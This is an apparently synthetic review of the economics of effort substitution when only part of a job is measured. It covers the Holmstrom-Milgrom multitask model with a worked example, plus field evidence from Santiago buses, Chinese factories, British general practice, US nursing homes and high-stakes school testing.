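# Effort substitution under partial performance measurement: the evidence and what it implies for AI certification

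## What happens when only part of a job is measured

Partial performance measurement means judging or rewarding someone on only some of the outputs that matter in a job. Until 2007, some bus companies in Santiago, Chile, paid their drivers for each passenger they carried, while others on similar routes paid a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two systems and found that passengers waited 13% less for a bus where drivers were paid per passenger, but those drivers had 67% more accidents per kilometre.

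The drivers paid per passenger had a reason to race to the next stop and no comparable reward for driving carefully. Economists call the result effort substitution, a shift of effort from unmeasured outputs to measured ones. It is a form of gaming in the broad sense of raising a measured figure without serving its purpose. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, a study of emergency departments in England, Kelman and Friedman distinguish the two terms and use "gaming" only for making measured performance look better than it is.

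People can also raise a figure by picking clients or pupils who will score well and turning away those who need more help. They can alter the record without changing the work. If they know when the inspector is coming, they can perform well only on that day. A company that wants a safety certificate covering only some properties of its AI system is in much the same position as the bus drivers.

Two well-known sayings express the general worry. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was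 supposed to track.

The British economist Charles Goodhart did not mean his law very seriously. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he calls it a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. At the Bank of England, he had helped to estimate how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship for broad money, the Bank's preferred indicator, broke down within a couple of years, while the relationship for a narrower measure held up. He noticed the same pattern abroad, where the measure that failed worst was nearly always the one the central bank had chosen. But he attributed much of the British failure to new rules that encouraged banks to compete for deposits, so the episode is weak evidence for a general law. Goodhart's law also doesn't include a mechanism or a way to tell when the damage will be large and when there will be none.

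### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied a mechanism for effort substitution while trying to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking, curiosity, and practice in speaking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test.

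In the model, an employer hires an agent who divides effort between basic skills (t1) and higher-order thinking (t2). Both efforts contribute to the employer's benefit, B(t1, t2), and to a single joint cost to the agent, C(t1, t2). The employer cannot observe t2. For t1 there is a test score x, equal to t1 plus random noise, and the employer pays the agent a fixed sum plus α1 for every point of x.

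The agent increases effort on the measured task, t1, until the burden of one more unit equals the reward, α1. Effort on the unmeasured task, t2, earns nothing, so the agent does only as much of it as they find worthwhile for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this amount is above zero, so teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being rewarded for it. If it were zero, there would be no such teaching for a bonus on test scores to displace.

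The bonus's effect on t2 depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the agent, as when both must be done late in the afternoon, when the agent is tired. They are complements if more effort on one makes the other easier, as when a class that has mastered fractions is easier to teach a puzzle that uses them.

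The employer then looks for the α1 that gives the largest total benefit after the agent's costs, including the cost of bearing risk. The answer is

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·σ1²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

where

- α1 is the best reward per unit of measured output;
- B1 and B2 are what one more unit of effort on task 1 and on task 2 is worth to the employer;
- C11 and C22 measure how fast the cost of an extra unit of each task climbs as the agent does more of it;
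- C12 measures how much a little more of one task adds to the cost of an extra unit of the other, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements;
- r is the agent's dislike of risk;
- σ1² is the variance of the noise in the score.

When a bonus raises t1 by one unit, the agent changes t2 by −C12/C22 units, so the numerator is the value of the unit gained less the value of whatever the agent stops doing to produce it. The denominator reflects noise in the score, which makes pay vary for reasons outside the agent's control. A cautious agent wants compensation for that risk, so the employer does better to attach less pay to a noisy score.

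If the tasks are substitutes, the best reward on the measured task falls, even though the employer can measure that task as well as before. C12 also raises the reward slightly through the denominator, but the net effect is a fall unless the unmeasured task is worth very little. If the tasks are complements, the best reward rises. If B2·C12/C22 is larger than B1, the formula gives a negative reward, meaning the employer would like to discourage the measured output. But an agent who can keep the score low without effort would profit from a negative reward, so in that case the employer's best choice is to pay nothing for the score, however accurate it is.

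Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example, in which a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without at least some of these, and the builder does not mind which task an hour goes to. On a flat fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder will put all of that effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

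The result is neat, but it depends mostly on the assumption about hours. In that half of the paper, effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on another, which guarantees that rewarding one task will draw effort from the rest. The general formula doesn't guarantee this, because C12 can be positive or negative, and only data can show which.

The facts that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fit the theory, but they do not quite settle whether effort substitution happens either. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's took royalties of at most 10% of sales from franchise holders, who therefore kept most of any extra revenue. Managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. But these patterns are evidence about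 how firms write contracts, and a firm may write a cautious contract because it fears effort substitution that would never have happened.

Changes in pay come closer to testing whether tasks are substitutes. If they are, an employer can get more of the unmeasured task by paying less for the measured one. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel, describes two cases. Quebec moved physicians from a fee for each service to a mix of a daily fee and smaller fees per service. The physicians then provided fewer billable services but spent longer on each. An international law firm cut its partners' commission on billable hours and added a bonus for training junior staff, speaking at conferences and other unbilled work. Partners' unbilled hours rose and their billed hours fell. The Quebec case is the clearer test because the law firm changed both rewards at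 once. Even so, the extra time physicians spent on each service doesn't show whether patients became healthier.

The model also implies remedies other than weaker bonuses. An employer can forbid or restrict the activities that compete for the agent's attention, or divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks on strong incentives and another does the hard-to-measure ones on a flat wage. Measuring more of the job is another option, but it has drawbacks. Bartel describes a distributor of heating and plumbing products that scored its branches on 16 equally weighted measures. Sales and costs both rose, and profits improved only in branches with experienced managers.

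### A worked example

Numbers make the formula easier to follow. Suppose an agent chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

(1 + b)·t1 + t2 − t1²/2 − t2²/2 − g·t1·t2

The agent gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of either task, plus a bonus b for each unit of task 1. The two squared terms are the burden of each task, which rises as the agent does more of it. The last term is the interaction between the tasks, where g is C12 from the formula. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes and negative when they are complements, and it must lie between −1 and 1 for the problem to have a sensible solution.

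At the best choice a small change in either effort brings no gain, which gives two equations: 1 + b = t1 + g·t2, and 1 = t2 + g·t1. Solving them,

t1 = (1 + b − g) / (1 − g²)  and  t2 = (1 − g − g·b) / (1 − g²)

The table shows what happens to the agent as the bonus rises from 0 to 0.5. The last column applies the Holmstrom and Milgrom formula to the same agent, assuming that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the employer and that r·σ1² equals 1.

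| Interaction | t1 | t2 | Change in t2 per unit of t1 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.29 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 | +0.5 | 0.86 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the bonus halves effort on the unmeasured task. Total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.67, so in this example both sides of the quarrel over teachers' pay are right, because the teacher works harder overall but puts less effort into what is not on the test. When the tasks are complements, the same bonus raises effort on both. An observer who knew only the size of the bonus could not tell which case applied.

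The substitution reduces the total value of output only if a unit of t2 is worth more than 1/g units of t1, because each extra unit of t1 reduces t2 by g units. With g = 0.5, the threshold is 2. At the threshold, the numerator of the bonus formula reaches zero, and so does the best bonus. This rule counts only output, but an employer who must also compensate the agent for extra effort will lose from a sizeable bonus at a lower relative value of t2.

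In the example, with g still at 0.5, t2 reaches zero at b = 1. A larger bonus then raises t1 but cannot reduce t2 any further. A field study that begins after people have already abandoned the unmeasured task can therefore accurately report that stronger incentives did no harm.

### The transfer ratio

Field studies report their results in accidents, test points, defects and minutes, so comparing them requires a common measure. One candidate, based on the fourth column of the table, is the change in an unmeasured output, or in an independent check of the same skill, divided by the change in the measured output. This report calls it the transfer ratio, which is not a standard term in economics. It corresponds to −C12/C22 in the formula, but is calculated from observed changes in output. In the example, it equals −g.

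A ratio below zero means harm, since the unmeasured output fell while the measured one rose. If the ratio is between zero and one, the unmeasured output also improved, but by less than the measured one. People often misreport this partial carry-over as harm.

The meaning of a zero ratio depends on what the numerator measures. Suppose a school's mathematics scores go up. If the numerator is the change in science results and these stay the same, the ratio is zero and science has not been harmed. The ratio is also zero if the numerator is the change on a second, independent mathematics test and that test shows no improvement, but in this case the reported scores have risen without the pupils getting better at mathematics.

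The ratio requires both changes to be in comparable units, such as percentages or standard deviations, and it gives extreme values when the measured output has barely changed. It also doesn't account for how much each output matters. A ratio of −0.5 may be a good trade-off if the unmeasured output is tidy paperwork but a terrible one if it is road safety.

Paying for one part of a job can improve one unpaid part and worsen another. Santiago's bus companies paid drivers by the passenger, and neither waiting times nor safety affected their pay. Drivers kept away from the bus ahead or overtook it to reach stops full of waiting passengers. People at the roadside helped by noting arrival times and selling them to the next driver. Competing for passengers in this way reduced bunching and shortened waits, but it also made the driving more aggressive. Anyone who had looked only at waiting times would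 have called the scheme a success and missed the harm to safety.

Theory therefore does not settle the sign of the ratio, and researchers disagree about what is typical. Weisbrod (2025), in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don’t Work*, argues that gaming undermines well-meant rewards across many public programmes. Kelman and Friedman looked for the distortions critics had predicted from a hospital waiting-time target and found none.

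### How researchers observe what the manager does not

A manager who measures only half of a job cannot tell from those figures what happened to the other half. Researchers have to find that out by other methods, each of which misses something different.

The most direct way to study the unmeasured part of a job is to inspect it without the workers' knowledge, as economists did with the quality of goods in Chinese factories. This works for anything an inspector can examine, though a manager would find it too expensive to do every day. It is little use for a quality such as a love of learning, which nobody knows how to inspect.

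In schools, the usual check on score gains is an audit test, a second test of the same subject with few or no consequences attached. If pupils have really learned more, they should do better on both tests. Some shortfall on the audit test can occur even when pupils have learned more, since the two tests may cover somewhat different material and pupils may not try as hard when the result does not count.

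A third approach is to compare with places that have no target or no bonus. The Santiago study did this, but its drivers were not randomly assigned to pay schemes. Bold drivers may have preferred commission work, in which case some of the extra accidents would have happened under either pay scheme. In the working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues report a survey in which 63% of per-passenger drivers said they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when two travelled together. This fits the incentive explanation, but it could also be because bold drivers chose commission work.

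Comparing the same people before and after a change in pay deals with part of this problem, but employers usually change other things at the same time. Bartel points out that a new pay plan may come with new training, new recruits or new reporting lines. The better studies therefore also follow a similar group whose pay stayed the same, and subtract that group's change from the change in the group with the new plan.

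Finally, researchers can look for a threshold effect. When a reward depends on passing a mark or meeting a deadline, results may cluster just above the mark or just before the deadline instead of spreading out smoothly. One study in Bartel's review looked at a software company whose commissions grew more generous as a salesperson closed more deals within a quarter. Completed deals spiked on the quarter's last day. Discounts to customers ran above 35% at the start and end of the quarter and below 30% in the middle, and salespeople's manipulation of deal timing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

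The discounts make that case convincing, because bunching alone shows that people responded to the threshold, but not how. When many patients leave an emergency department just before a four-hour limit, staff may have treated them sooner, or someone may have adjusted the recorded time.

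## Neglect of unmeasured quality in factories, clinics and nursing homes

Field data on workers whose managers cannot see the quality of their work are scarce, because where good records of quality exist, the manager usually has them too and can use them to reward or punish workers. The economists who studied Chinese factories avoided this problem by hiring secret inspectors.

### A one-day bonus in Chinese factories

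*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers in five electronics and clock factories in Fujian province and recorded 2,272 hours of work. Working individually, they packed wall clocks and alarms, pressed components into clock modules or twisted metal threads. Managers recorded how many units each worker finished, but they checked the quality of at most 5% of units and did not record who had made the faulty ones, so a careless worker ran almost no risk.

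After some hours of normal work, each worker received one of two letters. One thanked them for their hard work, and the other also offered a bonus, for that day only, on every unit above an hourly target. In one clock factory the offer was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700. The targets averaged 24% above normal output, and in a typical session the bonus came to about 40% of a day's pay. The groups swapped in the next round, which let the researchers compare each worker's performance with and without the bonus. Inspectors examined every unit out of the workers' sight and noted who had made it. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment.

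Workers with the bonus produced about 16% more per hour than workers with only the thank-you letter, but they also made more mistakes. Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate rose by 72.4%. The raw averages show a smaller increase of a third, from 1.2% of all possible mistakes with the letter alone to 1.6% with the bonus (p = 0.06). The larger figure comes from a model that uses the logarithm of each hour's defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to one is an enormous proportional increase. They report that the conclusion holds with a different added number and with the raw rates, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

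The transfer ratio is negative here, but its size depends on how one expresses quality. Defects rose 33% while output rose 16%, which gives a ratio of about −2. But the share of possible mistakes that workers avoided fell only from 98.8% to 98.4%, which gives about −0.025.

The bonus may well have been profitable for the factories. If each unit offers one chance of a mistake, then for every 1,000 units and 12 defects under the thank-you letter, the bonus would yield about 1,160 units and 19 defects. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the extra output outweighs the extra defects unless one defect costs as much as two dozen finished units. A badly fitted brake might cost that much, unlike a badly packed wall clock.

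Almost all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage.

| Normal pay | Outcome | Before the letters | Thank-you letter | Letter with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | Hours in which the worker met the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Fixed hourly wage | Defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | Hours in which the worker met the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
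| Piece rate | Defect rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

The bonus raised the output of fixed-wage workers by about 29% compared with the letter alone. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate barely changed. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report a statistically significant loss of quality only for the fixed-wage group.

Their explanation is that workers on piece rates were already close to the most they could produce, so an extra bonus could not raise their output much and took little effort away from quality. The workers' very low defect rates count against another possible explanation, that they had given up on quality long before the experiment and had no effort left to divert from it.

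But the two groups differed in their work as well as their normal pay. All the piece-rate workers pressed components into clocks or twisted thread, while all the fixed-wage workers packed or assembled products. The alarm job, for instance, involved plugging in a circuit, sticking on a label, folding the instructions and boxing everything up, with a chance of a mistake at each step. The experiment therefore cannot show whether piece-rate pay protected quality or the piece-rate workers' jobs were just harder to get wrong.

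Many earlier studies of piece rates found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because someone could usually see the quality. In a study of American windscreen fitters, anyone who installed a windscreen badly had to replace it at their own expense. In one of the same Chinese factories, Hossain and List had earlier tested a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no harm to quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to send in their reports by a deadline. The reports arrived faster, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their comments to the papers' authors, who did not, became slightly shorter.

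### What workers infer about monitoring

Workers often do not know how closely anyone will check their work, and how they are paid may give them a clue. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired temporary workers through an agency to prepare several thousand fundraising letters for a charity. They paid 35 workers $9 an hour and the other 31 workers $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. For each envelope, the worker matched a letter to an address label, picked the right enclosures and looked up the household in a long list so that nobody would receive two letters. The researchers later had staff check every envelope.

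The workers paid by the envelope neither produced more nor made more mistakes, contrary to the two-task model's prediction. They packed 13 envelopes an hour against 14 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their mistakes in the tedious looking-up task fell from 0.49 to 0.20 per envelope, and critical errors, such as sending one household's letter to another, fell from 0.034 to 0.003.

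The fall in looking-up mistakes is more convincing than the difference in critical errors. Among the hourly workers, the standard deviation of critical errors was five times the average, so a few very careless people probably made most of them. The difference between hourly and piece-rate workers is also only marginally significant after allowing for age, education and other characteristics. We can't calculate a useful transfer ratio, because the piece rate improved only the work it did not reward.

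Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute this to what the workers inferred about their employer. An employer who pays by the envelope has to count envelopes, and one organised enough to do that may also be good at spotting mistakes. A worker who reasons this way will take more care when offered a piece rate, even though the contract does not mention quality.

In a laboratory test of the idea, students played managers and workers. A quarter of the managers could offer a piece rate for free and always caught poor work, for which the worker paid a fine. The rest had to pay to offer a piece rate and could not punish poor work. Workers could not tell which kind of manager they had. They chose one level for quantity and one for quality, each either 1 or 2.

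In one version of the game, a computer picked the pay scheme at random, so workers could learn nothing about the manager from it. Workers on piece rates raised quantity from 1.0 to 2.0 on average and cut quality from 1.4 to 1.2, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. In the other version, managers picked the scheme themselves. Those who could catch poor work usually offered a piece rate, and the others almost never did. Workers responded to the same piece rate by raising quantity from 1.0 to 1.9 and quality from 1.3 to 1.8.

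The result shows that people can draw this inference, but the game made it easy. The researchers designed it so that managers who could measure quantity cheaply were also good at detecting poor quality, which is not true of every employer. The game also does not prove that the envelope packers reasoned the same way.

Gratitude is a rival explanation, since workers on the piece rate earned about $1.60 an hour more than the others and may have wanted to repay the employer with careful work. To test this, the researchers hired another group for "between $9/hr and $18/hr" and told them on arrival that they would get the full $18. This much larger gift had little effect on output or on most kinds of mistake. Looking-up mistakes fell from 0.52 to 0.33 per envelope, but the difference was not significant after controlling for workers' characteristics. Gratitude might explain some of the improvement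 under the piece rate, but probably not most of it.

Beliefs about inspection may explain why the Chinese and American results differ. The factory workers were regular employees who knew that checks were light and that nobody could trace a fault to them. The temporary workers were new to the employer, had to do well on the first day to be invited back for the second, and depended on the agency for their next job. If this explanation is right, a piece rate's benefit to quality could disappear once workers learn that no one is checking their work.

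### Paid and unpaid activities in British general practice

Doctors' records let researchers follow measured and unmeasured work for several years. In April 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to their performance on 146 indicators. In 2007, full marks were worth about £31,000 per doctor. Doctors could earn money for checking the blood pressure of a patient with diabetes, for example, but not for checking the blood sugar of a patient with high blood pressure.

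*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined 23 activities that earned money and 19 that did not, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. For each activity, the study extended the trend from April 2000 to March 2003 and compared it with what doctors did after the payments began. It left patients out of the unpaid group if another of their illnesses made an unpaid check payable. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the actual and projected share of patients who received each kind of care.

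| Activity | First year of payments (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tests and measurements | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unpaid tests and measurements | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year changes in care the scheme did not reward were not statistically significant, but by the third year both kinds of this care had fallen below their projected levels. Doran and colleagues conclude that the scheme's improvements seem to have come at the expense of "small detrimental effects" on unrewarded care.

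Unpaid care did not generally get worse, though. Between 2002–03 and 2006–07, doctors did 14 of the 19 unpaid activities more often, and none of the other five fell by more than two percentage points. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 46% to 78%. This was still one of the biggest shortfalls in the study, because the earlier trend would have taken it to 91%.

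The choice of comparison changes the sign of the transfer ratio. On simple averages of the study's figures, unpaid tests rose from 42% to 62% of eligible patients between 2002–03 and 2006–07, while paid tests rose from 61% to 91%. That gives a ratio of about 0.7, or partial carry-over. The ratio is −1.4 when third-year results are compared with the projections instead. The better estimate depends on whether doctors would have kept improving at the old pace without the payments.

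Nobody can know what would have happened without the scheme, because it started nationwide at once. In their reply to critics of *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran and colleagues agree that a trial would have been better, but argue that following trends is the best method when there is no control group. They also tested their projections by using the first two years of data to predict the third, and found only small errors. But that test covered a projection of one year, while the results for the scheme's third year depend on a projection of four.

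The results for paid activities are another reason for caution. Between the first and third years, paid tests fell from 14.5 points above their projected trend to 3.9 points above it, a bigger drop than for unpaid tests. Doran and colleagues offer several explanations, including that most practices had already done enough in the first year to earn the maximum and had no financial reason to do more. That could well be right, but if the projections were too steep, both groups would also fall relative to them, and some of the apparent neglect of unpaid care would be an artefact of the method.

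*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found that the median activity the scheme did not pay for was 1.9 points below its trend after three years. That figure comes from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so it does not independently confirm their result. The median activity the scheme did pay for was 6.1 points above its trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three.

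The review also describes effects on things the scheme did not reward. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the scheme began. In interviews, many practice staff said they were giving less attention to work the scheme did not pay for and to what patients wanted to talk about. Other studies found that rewarded practices carried over to unrewarded care. For example, doctors recorded risk factors more often even for groups of patients to whom the payments did not apply.

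The effects of stopping the payments are easier to interpret. The scheme dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland abolished all the payments in 2016. Three years after an activity stopped earning money, its recorded rate was typically 12.8 points lower than expected. These rates had been steady beforehand, so they actually fell rather than just failing to keep up with a steep upward trend. Some doctors may have kept providing the care but stopped recording it. Even if they provided less of it, this is only partly evidence of effort substitution, because Scotland no longer had any QOF payments to draw their effort elsewhere.

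Tower Hamlets, in east London, let practices leave the QOF without losing money and join a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Of its 36 practices, 29 did so. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) compared them with the seven that stayed and found a small but statistically significant reduction in their QOF results. Those results cover the old targets, so they cannot show whether patients received more holistic care.

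### Published ratings of nursing homes

American nursing homes have been competing on published scores since 2002, when the federal government began releasing quality measures for each home, first in six states and then nationwide. The measures covered only some aspects of care. A home with good scores may attract more residents, though it does not receive a bonus.

In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. Demand became sensitive to the published scores, which gave the homes a reason to concentrate on them. Lu found no evidence that they cut the resources they devoted to quality. Effort substitution predicts this pattern when a home keeps the same staff but directs them to different work. The finding is stronger than the one for British doctors, whose unpaid work mostly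 kept improving.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse found more hopeful results in a 2009 study of people staying briefly in nursing homes after leaving hospital. They found that unpublished aspects of care generally improved once the ratings began, most of all in homes that scored well on the published measures or improved a lot on them. In homes with low scores, unpublished care stayed the same or got worse.

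Both answers can be right, because short-stay patients recovering from an operation need different care from long-term residents, and the unpublished measures in the two studies may respond differently. The split between high-scoring and low-scoring homes also suggests that the tasks are complements in some homes and substitutes in others. A well-run home might respond to the ratings with better training or supervision, which would help with almost everything its nurses do. A home that is short of staff may only be able to improve a published score by taking nurses away from other work. The average effect across all homes could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which residents and kinds of care a researcher studies.

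This explanation is plausible but unproven. High-scoring homes may have been improving for reasons unrelated to the ratings, in which case their care would have improved on both published and unpublished measures anyway.

The ratings may not have had much effect even on the care they covered. *Does information matter*, which used the gap between the ratings' launch in the first six states and their later launch in the rest of the country, found that they generally had no relation to the quality of care or to demand. However, homes with more local competition improved more than homes with less. If the published measures barely changed in most places, there was little reason for the unpublished ones to get worse.

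The homes also supply some of the information behind their own ratings, so a better score may not mean better care. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of inaccurate self-reporting by nursing homes, had no direct evidence of false reports but called them a "strong possibility". If some homes did inflate their published scores, a transfer ratio based on those scores would understate how much unpublished care changed for each unit of real improvement.

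## Teaching to the test

It is hard to check what a nursing home reports about its own care, but anyone who doubts a school's test scores can give the pupils another test. Scores are open to doubt because a test covers only a small part of a subject. A score on forty questions about third-grade mathematics is useful only if pupils who do well on those forty would also do well on the thousands left out. Pollsters rely on similar reasoning. A candidate who got the list of 1,000 people in a poll and canvassed only them would do much better in the poll but hardly any better in the election.

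### How teaching narrows

Scores from different years are comparable only if the tests are alike, so test makers tend to keep the same format and mix of topics. Texas wrote new questions for its state test every year in the 1990s, but *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) describes the format and content as very similar from year to year. After a few rounds, teachers can tell which topics always come up, which never do and how the questions will look. If the results affect their jobs or their pupils' promotion to the next grade, they have good reason to spend more time on the topics that come up and less on the rest. Scores then rise, but they overstate how well pupils know the subject, because pupils know the tested topics better than the untested ones. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise more than the learning they are supposed to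 show.

Moving time towards tested topics, which researchers call reallocation, can be useful. If a test weights fractions heavily and a teacher makes room for them by dropping something of little importance, the pupils are better off. Reallocation does harm when the neglected topics also matter, because the score rises while pupils' knowledge of those topics, which the score is supposed to reflect, declines.

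Coaching means teaching pupils to exploit details of the test itself. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, and his colleagues illustrate it with Pythagoras's theorem, which says that in a right-angled triangle the square of the longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two. In most such triangles, at least one side is not a whole number. If the shorter sides are 4 and 7, the longest is the square root of 65, or about 8.06. Test writers who want whole-number answers therefore keep using a few triangles, such as 3-4-5 and 5-12-13. A pupil who memorises those two sets of numbers can answer the usual questions without knowing the theorem, but cannot find the longest side when the other two are 4 and 7.

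In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), education researcher Lorrie Shepard describes a third-grade test on which pupils had to circle one-third of three ice cream cones. The district's practice materials had the same exercise with three umbrellas. Shepard writes that many pupils who have practised only this exercise cannot circle two-thirds of three cones, let alone two-thirds of nine Popsicle sticks. She also describes a randomised experiment in which Marilyn Koczor taught some pupils to convert Roman numerals to Arabic ones and others to do the reverse. Pupils tested in the direction they had not practised scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

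### The return of an old test

In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave third-graders in a large, poor American city a test that their school district had stopped using four years earlier. The researchers agreed not to name the district or its two commercial multiple-choice tests, so *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991) calls the old test Test C and its replacement Test B. Scores are in years and months of schooling, and an average American third-grader would score 3.7 in spring.

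| Maths test | Year | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, the district's test until 1986 | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, in its first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, which the researchers brought back | 1990 | 3.8 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, and recovered within a few years. By then the city's children were about four months behind the children of 1986 on Test C, although the rising scores on Test B would have led newspaper readers to conclude that they were getting better at maths. They may not have known less maths than the children of 1986, whose scores had probably benefited from years of preparation for Test C. This advantage would have disappeared once teachers began preparing pupils for Test B.

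The results for reading are less clear. Reading scores fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and recovered little afterward, and by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

To check whether pupils had done badly on the old test simply because it did not count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The median scores were within a month of the district's own results. Low effort therefore cannot explain much of the gap, unless the pupils' recent practice made up for it.

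The team also wrote its own test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder for everyone, the researchers calibrated the test in two other districts where Test B was not high-stakes. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than they had on Test B. They had learned some maths but could show it much better in a familiar format.

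### Chicago's promotion and probation policy

The 1991 study covers one grade in one district and does not measure what pupils would have learned without the pressure of a high-stakes test. Chicago's records allow a better estimate. In 1996–97, the city began requiring pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades to reach minimum scores in reading and maths before they could move up. They took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that districts across the country bought from a publisher. Those who fell short went to summer school for six weeks and retook the test. About 20% of third-graders and 10–15% of sixth- and eighth-graders repeated the year.

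The policy also put pressure on teachers. The city placed 71 elementary schools on probation because fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school on probation did not improve, the district could dismiss or reassign its staff.

Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used results from 1993 to 1996 to predict how later pupils would have done without the policy, allowing for their backgrounds, earlier achievement and existing trends. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction and reading scores about 0.20. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it. A comparison with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, none of which had a similar policy, gave slightly larger gains. These gains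 are substantial for a school reform. For comparison, a randomised experiment in Tennessee that cut classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised achievement by about 0.20 standard deviations.

Chicago's pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which did not affect promotion or probation. State-test scores rose too, but in the third and sixth grades they had been catching up with those of other urban districts in Illinois since before the policy, and they did not jump in 1997. Chicago gained between 0.23 and 0.31 standard deviations on the other districts, depending on grade and subject, but Jacob's estimates range from −0.18 to +0.02 after adjustment for earlier trends.

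These figures are in standard deviations of school averages, while those for the Iowa test are in standard deviations of pupils' scores, so dividing one by the other would not give a proper transfer ratio. Still, the adjusted estimates imply a ratio of about zero or slightly below, and the unadjusted estimates imply a clearly positive one. As with the British doctors, which ratio is right depends on whether the earlier improvement would have continued.

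Chicago's scores on the state test may not show whether its gains on the Iowa test were genuine. Before 1996, the state test was the one that mattered. Newspapers printed each school's results, and in 1995 the state began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the early improvement on the state test may have come from preparation that schools then gave up to prepare for the Iowa test. Jacob adds in *High Stakes in Chicago*, an Education Next article for general readers, that pupils may have stopped trying as hard on the state test once it no longer seemed relevant. The state test also had more problem-solving and less plain arithmetic than the Iowa test. Jacob therefore does not conclude that the Iowa gains were mostly inflation or mostly genuine.

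Chicago's pupils took the same version of the Iowa test in 1998 as pupils had taken in 1994 and 1996, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic maths questions (computation and number concepts) and by 1.7 points on more complex ones (estimation, data interpretation and problem-solving). Pupils improved by 5.7 points on computation with fractions but did not improve at choosing a strategy to solve a word problem. The 1.7-point rise is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two rises is not.

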